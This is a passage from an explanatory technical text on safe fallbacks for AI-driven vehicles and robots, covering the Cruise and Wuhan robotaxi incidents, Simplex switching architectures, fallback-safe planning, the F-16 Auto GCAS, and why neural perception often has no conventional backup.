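Exponent found that the Cruise car had correctly detected and tracked both the woman and the other car before the first collision, according to the IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. The Cruise car then hit her at 18.6 miles per hour (30 km/h) and stopped. Its software classified the collision as a side impact and started to pull the car over with the woman still underneath. The car moved towards the outermost lane at up to 7.7 miles per hour (12 km/h) and dragged her about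 20 feet (6 metres), according to figures from the commissioned report in Smart Cities Dive. She survived with serious injuries.

Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors that, according to Exponent, led the car to drive on. The car failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of it had hit her and miscalculated its position on the road. Without these errors, it should have made an emergency stop and stayed there.

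Pulling over was a reasonable response to the collision the software had inferred. After a minor side impact, a car is usually safer out of traffic, and pulling over is the kind of stop the industry consortium prefers. Smith's expected condition would also give the right answer here, because a person under the car is part of the driving environment and rules out moving, but a system can apply that condition only if it has detected the person.

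Other people had little time to prevent the second injury. If the car's speed rose steadily from zero to 7.7 miles per hour over 20 feet, the movement took about three and a half seconds. A remote operator would have had to notice the error, understand it and send a command in that time.

The draft of the 2026 global rules required a driverless car to remain stationary after a collision unless a "road safety agent" directed it to move. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objected that the rule seemed to assume such an agent would arrive at once, although emergency response times vary widely in the United States. A car that waits half an hour in a fast lane is also dangerous. The Cruise case is still a reason to stay put on a city street, where traffic is slower and someone may be under the car.

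Cruise at first told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman, not that it had then moved again and dragged her, according to documents reviewed by Bloomberg and described in Fortune (2024). California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise acknowledged that the department's reasons included the company's failure to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Many of Cruise's leaders lost their jobs, and the company cut 24 per cent of its workforce.

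### The Wuhan stoppage

Driverless taxis caused a problem in Wuhan, in central China, by staying where they had stopped. On the evening of 31 March 2026, taxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the technology company Baidu, stopped across the city and blocked roads. Police began receiving reports at 8.57 p.m. and later attributed the stoppage, which caused no injuries, to a suspected system failure, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026).

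The official statement said that numerous cars had stopped in the middle of roads and could not move. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) attributes the figure of at least 100 to a traffic officer in a video published by a Shanghai news outlet. The cause was still under investigation on 1 April, and "system failure" could refer to the cars, the company's servers or the connection between them.

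One passenger, Lu Guanggu, was on an elevated section of Wuhan's Third Ring Road when his taxi stopped abruptly. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, reports that Lu tried repeatedly to reach customer service but failed. About half an hour later, he received an automated message in the car giving the cause as a "network issue". He could have opened the doors but stayed inside because heavy traffic was passing close by. His journey, normally about 20 minutes, took nearly two hours. Online videos showed that other vehicles had hit some of the stopped taxis from behind.

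Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a communication failure between the cars and the company's servers was a more likely cause than a fault in the driving software. The number of cars that stopped at once and the message Lu heard both fit his explanation, but neither confirms it. A faulty software update could also stop many cars together, and an automated message may describe a symptom instead of the cause. Baidu had not responded publicly when Wang's article appeared.

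Whatever the cause, the taxis stayed stopped for much too long, though a stop of a few minutes might have been acceptable. With the invented figures above, one car standing in a fast lane for two hours has about a 2 per cent risk of a collision, and a hundred such cars would have about two collisions between them. Many of the Wuhan taxis were probably on slower streets, so these figures don't estimate the actual risk. Still, a risk that is tolerable for one stopped car may be too high when a whole fleet follows the same policy. Stopped cars can also block the roads that rescuers need, as Waymo's did during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025.

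Lu said his car left the main carriageway only after its emergency call system responded. If he is right, the car could still drive, and by Smith's standard it should have reached the roadside much earlier. His case also shows that the boundary in Smith's proposal can be hard to draw. If the car stopped because it had lost contact with a server, someone has to decide whether that server is part of the automated driving system or its environment. Counting it as environment would excuse the stop, even though Baidu chose how much its cars would depend on the connection.

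A few weeks later, the Chinese authorities suspended all new permits for autonomous driving nationwide, according to Bloomberg, cited in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026). Companies could not add cars to their fleets, start new tests or expand to more cities.

### Fixed and chosen responses

A fixed safe action is the same wherever the machine is. The train brake is one example, and a rule that a car stops whenever it loses its connection would be another. Engineers can test a fixed action thoroughly, and it can work without information from the component that may have failed. But they have to find one action that is acceptable everywhere. Stopping comes close to this for trains, because signals normally keep other trains away from a stopped one, but a taxi that stops on an elevated ring road has no such protection from traffic.

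A system that chooses its response to suit the situation can avoid this problem if it identifies the situation correctly. When a tyre bursts, the cameras still work, so the car can look for a good place to stop. When perception fails, the car may have to choose using the same doubtful information about the road that led to the alarm. The Cruise car had more than one possible response and picked the wrong one because it had misclassified the collision.

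Some of the information needed to choose a safe state is available before anything fails. A map can show whether the car is on a motorway or a side street and whether the road has a hard shoulder. Designers can use it to assign each stretch of road a default response for when the car's perception may be unreliable. The map narrows the choice but cannot settle it, because it does not show a person under the car or a lorry parked on the shoulder.

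The car can also make the choice in stages. After a collision on a city street, it could stop at once and move only when a person or an independent sensor has confirmed that the road ahead and the space beneath the car are clear. Under this rule, the Cruise car would have stayed still. The Wuhan taxis could have left the carriageway after a short wait, but only if they were able to drive and somebody had answered the passengers' calls. On a motorway, even the initial stop is dangerous, so it may be better for the car to slow down and keep moving towards the shoulder for as long as some of its sensing is reliable.

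At a minimum, the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium says, a car trying to reach a better place to stop should always be able to make a controlled stop in its path, with enough power to brake from its top speed. Once stopped, it must stay still even if the power fails. In 2019 the group left it to standards bodies to decide when a car should give up trying to park and stop where it is. ISO's 2024 standard gives high-level principles for choosing and changing the type of stop, but manufacturers still have to turn them into thresholds for a particular car.

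## Switching to a simpler conventional system

A controlled stop only helps if the car begins it while there is still room to stop. The Simplex architecture is a method for choosing that moment. It pairs an AI with a simpler conventional system and switches to that system just before it would be too late for it to prevent harm. *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Sha and colleagues, who proposed it in 1994 as a way to test new and complex controllers on safety-critical equipment.

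### How Simplex works

A controller turns measurements into commands, such as how hard to brake or steer. A Simplex system has two controllers and a switch between them.

1. The advanced controller runs the machine in normal operation. It performs well, but nobody has shown that it is always safe. A neural network can fill this role.
2. The baseline controller is the backup. It is simple enough for engineers to verify, and it may do nothing more than brake to a stop.
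3. The decision module is the switch. At short, regular intervals it works out where the advanced controller's next command would take the machine. If the backup could not keep the machine safe from there, the backup takes over at once and the machine never carries out the command.

The switch is a monitor that allows a command from the network only if the backup could still recover afterwards. Unlike a detector of unfamiliar images, it doesn't estimate whether the network is right, so it can allow a poor command and block a good one.

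The main advantage of a simpler backup is that engineers can concentrate their verification on the backup and the monitor. Civil aviation grades the rigour of development from level A, the strictest, down to level E. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, explain that if the monitor and the backup meet level A, current practice may allow the complex function to meet only level C. For a learned function, however, level C is enough only if the monitor correctly detects every failure condition in all operating conditions, and they find it unclear whether any monitor can. They also warn that in complicated designs the switching logic may need AI, which would make the safeguard as hard to verify as the function it guards.

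Instead of switching controllers, a filter can adjust the AI's command gradually. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a 2021 tutorial, contrasts such filters with Simplex, which replaces the controller.

### The recoverable region of a braking car

The switch needs to know the recoverable region, the set of situations from which a given backup can still keep the system safe. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define it for a machine that moves in short time steps. Let s be the state of the machine, such as its position and speed, let β(s) be the backup's command in that state, and let f(s, a) be the next state after a command a. The recoverable region R is the largest set of states that meets two conditions:

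- R contains no unsafe state.
- If s is in R, then f(s, β(s)) is also in R.

Once the backup takes over inside R, it therefore keeps the machine inside R, and the machine never reaches an unsafe state.

A car whose backup can only brake can still avoid a stationary obstacle if the obstacle is farther away than the car's braking distance. That distance is v²/(2b), where v is speed and b is deceleration. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, it is 33.3 metres.

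A switch at 33.3 metres could come too late, because the decision module checks only once in every interval T. In the worst case, the AI accelerates at its maximum rate a immediately after a check. By the next check the car has covered vT + ½aT² and its speed has risen to v + aT. The AI may therefore keep control for another interval only if

d ≥ vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)²/2b.

Suppose the AI can accelerate at 2 metres per second squared and the module checks every 0.1 seconds. The car may cover 2.01 metres before the next check and would then need 34.0 metres to stop from 20.2 metres per second, so the switch must happen at about 36 metres. The delay adds 2 metres to the plain braking distance, and the extra speed adds 0.7 metres.

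| Example | Switching distance |
|---|---|
| As above | 36 m |
| The module checks once a second | 61 m |
| The backup brakes at only 3 m/s² | 70 m |
| The car travels at 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 79 m |

The third row shows that softer braking, though easier on the drivers behind, almost doubles the distance at which the backup takes over from the AI. Because the backup can only brake, it also has to take over before the car is 30 metres from the obstacle, even if the AI could steer smoothly around it from there. A backup that could also steer would have a larger recoverable region and would need to intervene less, but it would be harder to verify.

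The formula assumes that the AI's next command will be the worst possible one. Phan and colleagues also describe a less cautious test, in which the module simulates the command the AI has proposed. If the AI is already braking at 2 metres per second squared, the car can wait until about 34.7 metres.

The guarantee holds only if the model of the car and the road is accurate. On a wet road the brakes may achieve 4 metres per second squared instead of 6. If the AI accelerated until the last permitted moment, the car would hit the obstacle at about 12 metres per second (42 km/h), even though the switch worked as designed. The guarantee also requires the car to start inside the recoverable region. A pedestrian who steps out 20 metres ahead immediately puts the car outside that region, whatever the AI does.

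### Returning control to the AI

In the original Simplex design, the advanced controller stayed disabled until somebody re-enabled it. This is cautious, but the backup may be unable to finish the task. For example, a car whose backup can only brake will stay where it stopped.

The simplest automatic rule, returning control to the AI as soon as the switching condition no longer holds, can make control alternate between the AI and the backup. Suppose the backup takes over 36 metres from an obstacle and brakes for a tenth of a second. The car is now 34.03 metres from the obstacle at 19.4 metres per second, and the formula requires only 33.96 metres, so the AI would regain control. If it then accelerated, the backup would have to take over again at the next check, and the passengers would feel the brakes release and reapply.

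Designers avoid this by making the condition for returning control to the AI stricter than the condition for switching to the backup. In the car, they could require enough room for the AI to accelerate for a full second before the backup has to act. At 20 metres per second, the AI would lose control at 36 metres but could regain it only at 61 metres or more. Engineers call this gap between the thresholds hysteresis, and household thermostats use it for the same reason.

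Phan and colleagues propose two rules for returning control to the AI. The first simulates the machine under the AI's control for a number of steps and returns control only if no switch would occur. The second requires the machine to be a certain distance inside the switching boundary. They used the second rule for a small simulated rover with a top speed of 0.8 metres per second. At that speed, the rover counts as recoverable if its nearest obstacle is at least 0.41 metres away, but the AI regains control only when the clearance reaches 0.81 metres. The exact margins made little difference in their experiments. The return rule affects how often control switches between the two systems, but it doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the switch keeps checking the AI after it regains control.

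The simulation rule needs a model of everything that could happen during those steps, which is feasible for a pendulum but much harder in traffic. Neither rule corrects the AI, so the AI may repeat its mistake if the low sun still dazzles the car's camera when it regains control.

### Neural Simplex: retraining after a switch

Phan and colleagues designed a version of Simplex that tries to correct the network. While the backup controls the machine, the network continues to propose commands, but the machine doesn't carry them out. The system simulates what each command would have done and uses the result to train the network by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns from numerical rewards. A command that would have taken the machine out of the recoverable region receives a large penalty.

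In a simulated test, a rover with 32 distance sensors had to reach a target among 12 round obstacles. Its backup system braked to a stop, picked a safe direction at random, turned and drove that way until the AI could take over or the rover had to brake again.

The backup took over in 456 of 10,000 runs from random starting points. It was in control for 70,974 time steps, or about two hours of simulated driving, and the system updated the network at each step. The researchers then ran several versions of the network without the backup, each from the same 1,000 starting points, and ended a run if the network proposed an unrecoverable command.

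| Retraining updates | Proposed an unrecoverable command | Ran out of time | Reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 35 | 865 |
| 20,000 | 79 | 49 | 872 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 50 | 907 |
| 71,000 | 8 | 22 | 970 |

Continuing the original training with 3 million more samples helped less than the 71,000 retraining updates, probably because those updates concentrate on situations the rover actually meets. But the obstacles were in the same places in training and testing, so the table does not show how well the improvement carries over to new surroundings. Even the best version made 8 unrecoverable proposals in 1,000 runs, so the rover still needs its backup.

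The second test was an artificial pancreas, a device that delivers insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. The device cannot remove insulin it has already delivered, so the strongest safety measure is to switch off the pump. The switch must therefore act before blood glucose becomes too low, while the insulin already in the body is still harmless. The researchers deliberately undertrained the network. The backup took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. Without the backup, the original network reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs, and the retrained network did so in none.

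Switching off the pump protects only against low glucose. A patient who goes long enough without insulin will develop dangerously high glucose, so this backup is also safe only for a limited time.

A third experiment, with a simulated pendulum, compared two ways of training the network. When the researchers replaced each unrecoverable command with a safe one and trained the network on the safe one, the network later proposed unrecoverable commands in all 1,000 test runs. When they kept the unrecoverable command as a training example and penalised it, the network proposed none in testing. A safeguard that corrects a network's commands during training without penalising the bad ones can therefore prevent the network from learning to avoid them.

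Retraining does not always help this much. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) applies a similar design to microgrids (small local electricity networks). In one configuration, the retrained controller did only slightly better than the original. Retraining in service also complicates certification, because the controller in use is no longer the one engineers tested.

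### The pendulum and rover experiments

Nesti and colleagues tested Simplex on physical machines. They ran the network and the safety functions on the same computer chip but separated them with a hypervisor, a layer of software that divides a computer into isolated virtual machines. The network cannot operate the motors directly and instead sends its commands to the safety functions, which accept or reject them. The separation protects the backup if the network's software crashes or an attacker takes it over. Three of the researchers have financial ties to the company that makes the hypervisor.

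The first machine was a Furuta pendulum, a rod that swings freely from the end of a motor-driven horizontal arm. The controller must balance the rod upright by moving the arm. The state x consists of the angles of the rod and the arm, and the speeds at which those angles change.

The researchers could not calculate the recoverable region exactly, so they fitted an ellipsoid inside it. A state x lies inside the ellipsoid if xᵀPx < 1, where P is a matrix that sets the ellipsoid's shape. They used xᵀPx as an index of instability, which is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the ellipsoid's edge. The backup takes over when the index reaches 1, and the network regains control only when it falls below 0.1. Because the index grows with the square of the deviation, the pendulum must return to within about a third of the distance from balance to the edge.

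The safe side checks the pendulum every 2 milliseconds and issues a command every 4 milliseconds. The backup also takes over if the network's answer arrives late. In 10,000 measurements, the slowest trip to the network and back took 3.98 milliseconds, which barely met the deadline. Computing the index took less than a thousandth of a millisecond.

When somebody pushed the rod hard, the network drove the pendulum towards instability. The backup took over, steadied the pendulum and handed control back to the network. The published result is a single recorded example, with no success rate over many pushes.

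The design also departs from the theory by testing the pendulum's current state instead of the state it will reach after the next command. One bad command could in principle carry the pendulum out of the recoverable region before the switch reacts. Nesti and colleagues left out the prediction because computing time was limited and the ellipsoid was a cautious estimate. They never saw the problem occur, but they recommend that designers account for it. They also sampled states on the ellipsoid's edge in simulation while varying the pendulum's properties by 5 per cent. The backup recovered from every sampled state, which supports the estimate but does not prove it.

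The second machine was a wheeled rover that had to drive about 20 metres along a corridor with two turns. A laser scanner measured the distance to the nearest surface straight ahead and at 45 degrees to each side. The researchers defined three zones by trial, according to how close the walls or obstacles were, rather than calculating a recoverable region. In the outermost zone, the safe side limited the rover to 1.5 metres per second, and in the next zone to 1 metre per second. In the innermost zone, the rover stopped, and the network regained control only after a person acknowledged the stop.

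To test the zones, the researchers commanded the rover to drive towards a wall at nearly its top speed of 3 metres per second, and it stopped in time. When they threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover, the safe side triggered a stop within one laser scan (100 milliseconds). In a third test, they imitated a cyberattack by doubling the network's speed commands. The rover weaved more than usual, but the zones limited its speed and it reached the end of the corridor without a collision or an emergency stop.

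As a compromise, the researchers kept the side zones small, because the corridor was only about 2 metres wide and wider zones would have caused many needless stops. They recorded no false alarms or missed obstacles, but they do not report enough runs to estimate a rate for either.

The rover's success provides little evidence about failures of vision. The network and the backup both steered by the same three laser distances, and the camera only looked for a printed code marking the end of the corridor, so the backup never had to do without information that only a camera could provide.

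### Restricting normal flight to keep a fallback available

A vision failure is harder for Simplex to handle, because the switch may lose the information needed to determine whether the machine can still recover. If a drone locates itself by camera and the network processing the images fails, it can no longer determine its position. Landing might then be unsafe, because the drone could be above a road. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) addresses this by restricting the drone's actions before any failure occurs.

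Their method starts from a fallback measurement, which remains accurate when vision fails. For the drone, it consists of the orientation and the velocity, which internal sensors supply. It does not include the position. The recovery policy is a control rule that uses only this measurement, and the recovery set is a set of safe states that the drone will never leave while it follows the rule. In symbols, X_R is a recovery set under the policy π_R if

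f(x, π_R(g(x)), w) ∈ X_R for every x in X_R and every disturbance w in W,

where g(x) is the fallback measurement in state x and W contains all the disturbances, such as gusts of wind, that the designers allow for. A simple example is a drone standing in a field with its motors off. It will stay there safely even though it cannot see.

The drone must still get to the field. MPC stands for model predictive control, a method in which a machine repeatedly plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and plans again. Sinha and colleagues have the drone make two plans each time:

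1. The normal plan pursues the task, using the position that the vision network estimates.
2. The fallback plan uses only the fallback measurement and leads to the recovery set within a fixed number of steps. It must work for every allowed disturbance and for every position error within a bound that the designers have chosen.
3. Both plans begin with the same command. The drone carries out that command and then plans again.
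4. If the monitor raises an alarm, the drone discards the new position estimate and follows the rest of its previous fallback plan. Once it reaches the recovery set, it follows the recovery policy.

During normal flight, the drone's main and fallback plans must share their first command, so the drone cannot take even a useful step unless a fallback plan can begin with it. After an alarm, the drone can use the earlier fallback plan because it made that plan while vision was still reliable.

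The researchers simulated a drone that moves up, down and sideways in wind, and gave it a perfect monitor. In one test, vision failed during a landing. A drone that had planned as if vision would always work crashed, while one with a fallback plan broke off the landing and flew up into open space.

In the other test, the drone had to cross a busy road and could land safely on either side but not on the road. At first it made sure it could still land on the near side. It slowed down as it approached the road and crossed only after it found a way to reach the far side without vision. For comparison, a second drone flew normally and looked for a fallback only after its vision failed. By then it could no longer reach either side, and it came down on the road.

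Real monitors are imperfect, so the researchers also developed a way to set the alarm threshold. They tested it in a realistic flight simulator on an aircraft taxiing along a runway. A network trained on 40,000 images from clear mornings estimated how far the aircraft was from the centre line and which way it was pointing. Rain, snow or darkness could make its estimates inaccurate. The aircraft had to stay within 6 metres of the centre line, and its fallback was to brake to a stop. The monitor scored each image by how poorly an autoencoder reconstructed it.

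The researchers recorded 100 runs and noted the monitor's score whenever the network's error first exceeded 1.3 metres or 7 degrees. They then set the threshold so that the monitor would have raised an alarm for most of these failures. If conditions in service match those in the recorded runs, the probability of missing a failure is at most δ + 1/(n + 1), where δ is a tolerance the designers choose and n is the number of recorded failures.

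In tests with the total set to 10 per cent, the aircraft never left the runway. More than 80 per cent of the runs in which it braked would otherwise have ended in an accident. Even with the total set to 5 per cent, the monitor almost never raised an alarm in a run without a perception failure.

These are good results from little data, but a limit of 10 per cent is far too high for passenger aircraft. A much lower limit would be hard to reach because, under the formula, designers need at least 100 recorded failures to guarantee 1 per cent, and about a million to guarantee one in a million, unless the monitor simply raises an alarm every time. The guarantee also weakens if the weather in service differs from the weather in the recorded runs.

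The method has no rule for returning control after an alarm. The aircraft stays stopped and the drone stays on the ground, even if the rain clears a minute later. Sinha and colleagues leave this to future work.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance in the F-16

Most of the evidence so far comes from simulations and laboratories, but one similar recovery function has been in service for years. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of a fighter jet that is about to hit the ground. It guards against human pilot error or incapacity, not AI failure.

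The pilot corresponds to the advanced controller, because a pilot is highly capable but can make a fatal mistake. High acceleration can make a pilot lose consciousness, and a pilot concentrating on a target may not notice the ground approaching. The system continuously compares the aircraft's position and performance with a digital map of the terrain. If it predicts a collision, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity, according to *Auto GCAS*, an account by the aircraft's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin. The pilot can override it.

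The system waits until the last moment to act, so that it rarely interferes with deliberate low flying. It must still leave the aircraft enough height to recover, just as the braking car needs enough distance to stop. For example, an aircraft diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres per second loses roughly 210 metres during such a pull-up, and it needs more height for the time it takes to roll upright.

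The US Air Force began installing the system on its F-16s in September 2014. Air Force Magazine reported that it saved two pilots within four months, the first during a steep strafing attack. In a later case, a student pilot from an allied country lost consciousness while training with the Arizona Air National Guard. The system began to pull the aircraft up, and the student woke during the manoeuvre and pulled harder.

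Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which helped develop it, gives lower totals of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* and 11 pilots and 10 aircraft in an article about AFRL and a national commission on military aviation safety. The totals probably differ because they date from different times. A photograph in the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) shows a technician servicing the system's components, so it was still in use that year.

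These figures are strong evidence that an automatic recovery function can work in service. At the time of Lockheed Martin's account, more than 600 F-16s carried the system, and flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground caused 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths. The laboratory claims the system can prevent 98 per cent of such deaths, but a count of saves cannot confirm this because it leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent. The count also leaves out any times the system pulled up unnecessarily.

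The problem is also easier for an F-16 than for a car. The ground does not move, and surveyors can map it in advance. Pulling up is the right response to almost any hillside, so the system needs only one manoeuvre, which engineers could test for years before it entered service. Flight tests on the F-16 began in 2009, after decades of research.

### The need for a trusted measurement

All these designs need measurements that stay reliable when the AI fails. The pendulum has sensors on its joints, the rover has a laser scanner, and the F-16 has its navigation system and terrain map. Phan and colleagues assume that both controllers know the complete state of the machine. They note that software can often reconstruct missing parts of that state from earlier measurements, but that this is prone to error.

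Even a small sensor error can make the switch happen too late. Suppose the braking car's sensor reads 36 metres when the obstacle is 33 metres away. If the AI accelerates for one more interval before the backup brakes, the car hits the obstacle at about 6 metres per second (22 km/h). Designers can add a margin for errors of known size, as Phan and colleagues did for the rover, but a larger margin makes the backup intervene more often. No reasonable margin covers a sensor that misses the obstacle altogether. Nesti and colleagues suggest adding a separate monitor for faults in the laser scanner.

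Sinha and colleagues' drone needs less information than the other systems because it can do without its position after an alarm. But it still needs its orientation and velocity, and its position estimate must have been accurate enough when it made the fallback plan. If the monitor does not detect when vision becomes unreliable, the drone may continue to make fallback plans that lead to the wrong place.

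The car facing the low sun could measure its distance to the lorry with a laser scanner, and a Simplex switch could then make the car brake in time. The scanner would help much less if the network had missed a red traffic light.

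## Why many AI functions have no conventional backup

A laser scanner can measure the distance to a traffic light but cannot detect whether the light is red or green. If the neural network that identifies the light's color fails, the car has no conventional system to replace it. Engineers have built backups into aircraft, trains and power stations for decades, but mainly to protect against a different kind of failure.

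### Duplicate channels and voting

The simplest form of redundancy is a second, identical channel. A channel is everything that turns a measurement into an output, such as a sensor, a computer and their power supply. If one channel stops producing output, the other takes over. If both keep working but give different answers, the system can detect the disagreement but cannot determine which answer is wrong.

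A third channel solves this problem. In two-out-of-three voting, the system accepts an answer when at least two channels agree on it, so the equipment keeps running when a single channel is faulty.

Suppose each channel has a one-in-a-thousand probability, p, of failing during a journey, and the failures are independent. Two duplicate channels both fail with probability p², or one in a million. A three-channel voting system fails when at least two channels do, with probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³, or about three in a million. The voting system is more likely to fail, but it copes with a channel that gives a wrong answer.

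Random hardware faults suit this treatment well because a cracked solder joint in one computer does not cause the same joint in another computer to fail on the same day.

Redundant channels protect poorly against common-cause failures. If each of three channels has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, and 2 per cent of those failures come from something that disables all three, such as a flood or the failure of a shared power supply, the probability of losing all three this way is 20 in a million. That is much higher than the three in a million from independent faults, and a fourth channel would not reduce it. For a software mistake, the shared proportion is 100 per cent because every copy contains the same mistake.

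Engineers therefore sometimes give the channels different designs. Fenn and colleagues note that the first version of ARP 4754, a guide to developing civil aircraft, listed dissimilar, independent designs for the same aircraft function as a standard pattern. Two teams can write different programs for the same function because both can work from a specification of what the program must do.

Neural networks also run on hardware, so duplicate channels are still useful. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (2026) describes a design by Suvizi and colleagues that duplicates the hardware running a car's perception network. The design detects hardware errors, such as a damaged chip doing the network's arithmetic incorrectly, and recovers from them with almost no added delay. It does not help when the arithmetic is correct and the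 network still labels a lorry as open road.

### The argument in four premises

The case against a conventional backup for the whole task has four premises:

1. A backup must perform the function well enough for the system to continue its task.
2. It must not fail at the same time and for the same reason as the original.
3. Designers often choose AI because nobody could specify the function completely or write it by hand. In those cases, a conventional system cannot perform it well enough.
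4. A copy of the same network makes the same mistake on the same input, so it fails together with the original.

For many AI functions, therefore, neither a conventional system nor a duplicate can take over the full task. A differently trained network or a person might be able to. This argument does not apply where designers chose AI for some other reason, such as cost.

Ferreira and colleagues argue that a simpler controller is hard to design for systems that depend on vision. Their argument explains why these systems so often default to emergency braking and handover to a driver. It is a judgement based on their review of the field, not a measurement, and it does not rule out building such a controller.

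### Whether a copy makes the same mistake

A trained network is a fixed series of calculations, so two copies that receive the same image produce the same labels. If three copies processed the image of the lorry in the glare, all three would output "open road". A voting system would count their agreement as confirmation, although it would provide no evidence that the label was correct.

Giving each copy its own camera helps only when a problem affects just one camera, such as dirt on its lens. But low sun shines into both lenses from the same direction. Moving a camera one metre sideways shifts the apparent position of a lorry 100 metres away by only about half a degree relative to the sun, roughly the sun's own width, so the same glare probably hides the lorry from both cameras.

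A second camera also doesn't help when the image is clear but unlike the images the AI was trained on. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector trained on summer images that then has to detect people in winter clothes. They point out that a backup sensor cannot solve this, because every camera would show the same clothes.

Bloomfield and colleagues calculate the benefit of combining sensors whose errors are independent. If five such sensors each find nine in ten of the objects present, and nine in ten of their detections are correct, a majority vote raises both figures to 99.1 per cent. They then consider two causes of error that could affect all five sensors. Rain makes every sensor less accurate, but probably in different ways, so disagreement between the sensors is likely to reveal the errors. An object missing from all the training data is worse, because all five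 may consistently fail to identify it.

If identical networks all missed the same 3 per cent of objects on the road, a majority vote among them could never find more than 97 per cent, however many sensors were used. Copies of a network therefore can't back each other up against such misses, unless a second sensor supplies a usefully different input.

### Whether anyone could write the function by hand

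A colour image from an ordinary high-definition camera consists of about six million numbers. A hand-written pedestrian detector would need rules for deciding from those numbers whether a person is there. The rules would have to work for adults and children, for people in coats and in wheelchairs, by day and by night. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) explains that engineers can state this goal but cannot translate it into requirements for individual pixels, and describes the translation as a major open problem.

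Even the pedestrian detectors of the 2000s, which looked for patterns of edges researchers had designed by hand, learned from examples how much weight to give each pattern. Ferreira and colleagues go further and argue that only deep neural networks can find pedestrians in colour images of surroundings as uncontrolled as a street.

A report published by ONR, the British nuclear regulator, applies the same reasoning to AI that controls something limited, such as the flow through a pipe. It argues that developers are likely to consider AI for such a function only where a complete specification is already hard to produce. If an ordinary algorithm could work out the correct decision for every input, conventional software or hardware would probably be the better choice.

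These arguments are strongest for recognising things by their appearance and weaker for simpler visual tasks. Early lane-departure warnings, for example, found painted lines using hand-written rules about bright, narrow stripes. These rules worked on a clean motorway but much less well on worn or snowy roads.

Developers also choose AI for functions that a conventional method can perform. Fenn and colleagues discuss a version of ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to avoid a collision. Its main channel consists of several neural networks. A second channel uses a lookup table, which lists the right advice for each situation, and takes over where the networks are known to perform poorly. The table can be correct everywhere, so it could in principle do the whole job. The designers used the networks because they need much less memory and power than the table.

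A complete table would therefore be a full conventional backup, but carrying it on the aircraft would give up the saving in memory. Such a table is possible because the inputs are a few quantities, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft, whereas no table could cover every possible street scene.

Price can also lead developers to choose AI. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes cheap sensors combined with a trained network as an attractive alternative to traditional ways of measuring a machine's situation. One of its examples is a network that estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead, with errors that can grow in rain and fog. Radar measures the same distance directly, so a car may lack a backup for this function simply because its maker did not fit radar.

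Makers sometimes remove a conventional system once the AI seems good enough. In 2021 Tesla began building cars for North America without the radar used in earlier versions, relying on cameras instead. The old method can be expensive to restore. If a warehouse stops printing barcodes because its cameras can recognise parcels, it cannot go back to scanning barcodes when recognition fails, even if it has kept the scanners.

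Nobody could write pedestrian recognition by hand, but people could write some other AI functions that way. The use of AI therefore does not by itself show that a conventional backup is impossible.

### How much of the function the backup needs

The argument assumes that the backup must let the system continue its task. But a car that only has to stop safely needs much less information than one that has to finish its trip.

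| What the car must do | What it needs to know | Whether conventional equipment can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Brake to a stop in its lane | Its own speed and, if possible, the distance to anything ahead or behind | Yes, with wheel sensors, radar and a laser scanner |
| Move to the hard shoulder and stop | Also the edge of the road and whether the shoulder is clear | Often, with an accurate map and a laser scanner |
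| Finish the trip through a city | Also traffic lights, signs, hand signals and which objects are people | No, at least not from camera images alone |

The strongest objection to the argument is that a machine without a full backup need not be helpless. Fenn and colleagues similarly distinguish between aircraft backups that are equivalent to the original function and those that provide only a "limp home" capability.

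Aslam and colleagues have designed a limited backup of this kind for a car. The software groups laser reflections that lie close together and fits a simple shape to each group, such as a rectangle for a vehicle or a cylinder for a pedestrian. When a monitor detects a scene unlike the training data, the car should switch to this software, then drive on under restrictions or make a controlled stop. Gaps in the training data do not affect the software because its rules are written by hand.

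The evidence so far does not show how well such a switch works. The researchers drove a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park towards a person lying on the ground. The monitor flagged the posture as unfamiliar, and the car made an emergency stop. But the researchers tested each monitor separately and had not yet validated the automatic switch to the hand-written software. A rule that expected an upright cylinder might also have failed to recognise the person as a pedestrian. The reflections from the person would still have been a good reason to stop, but they would not have been enough to predict whether the person was about to stand up.

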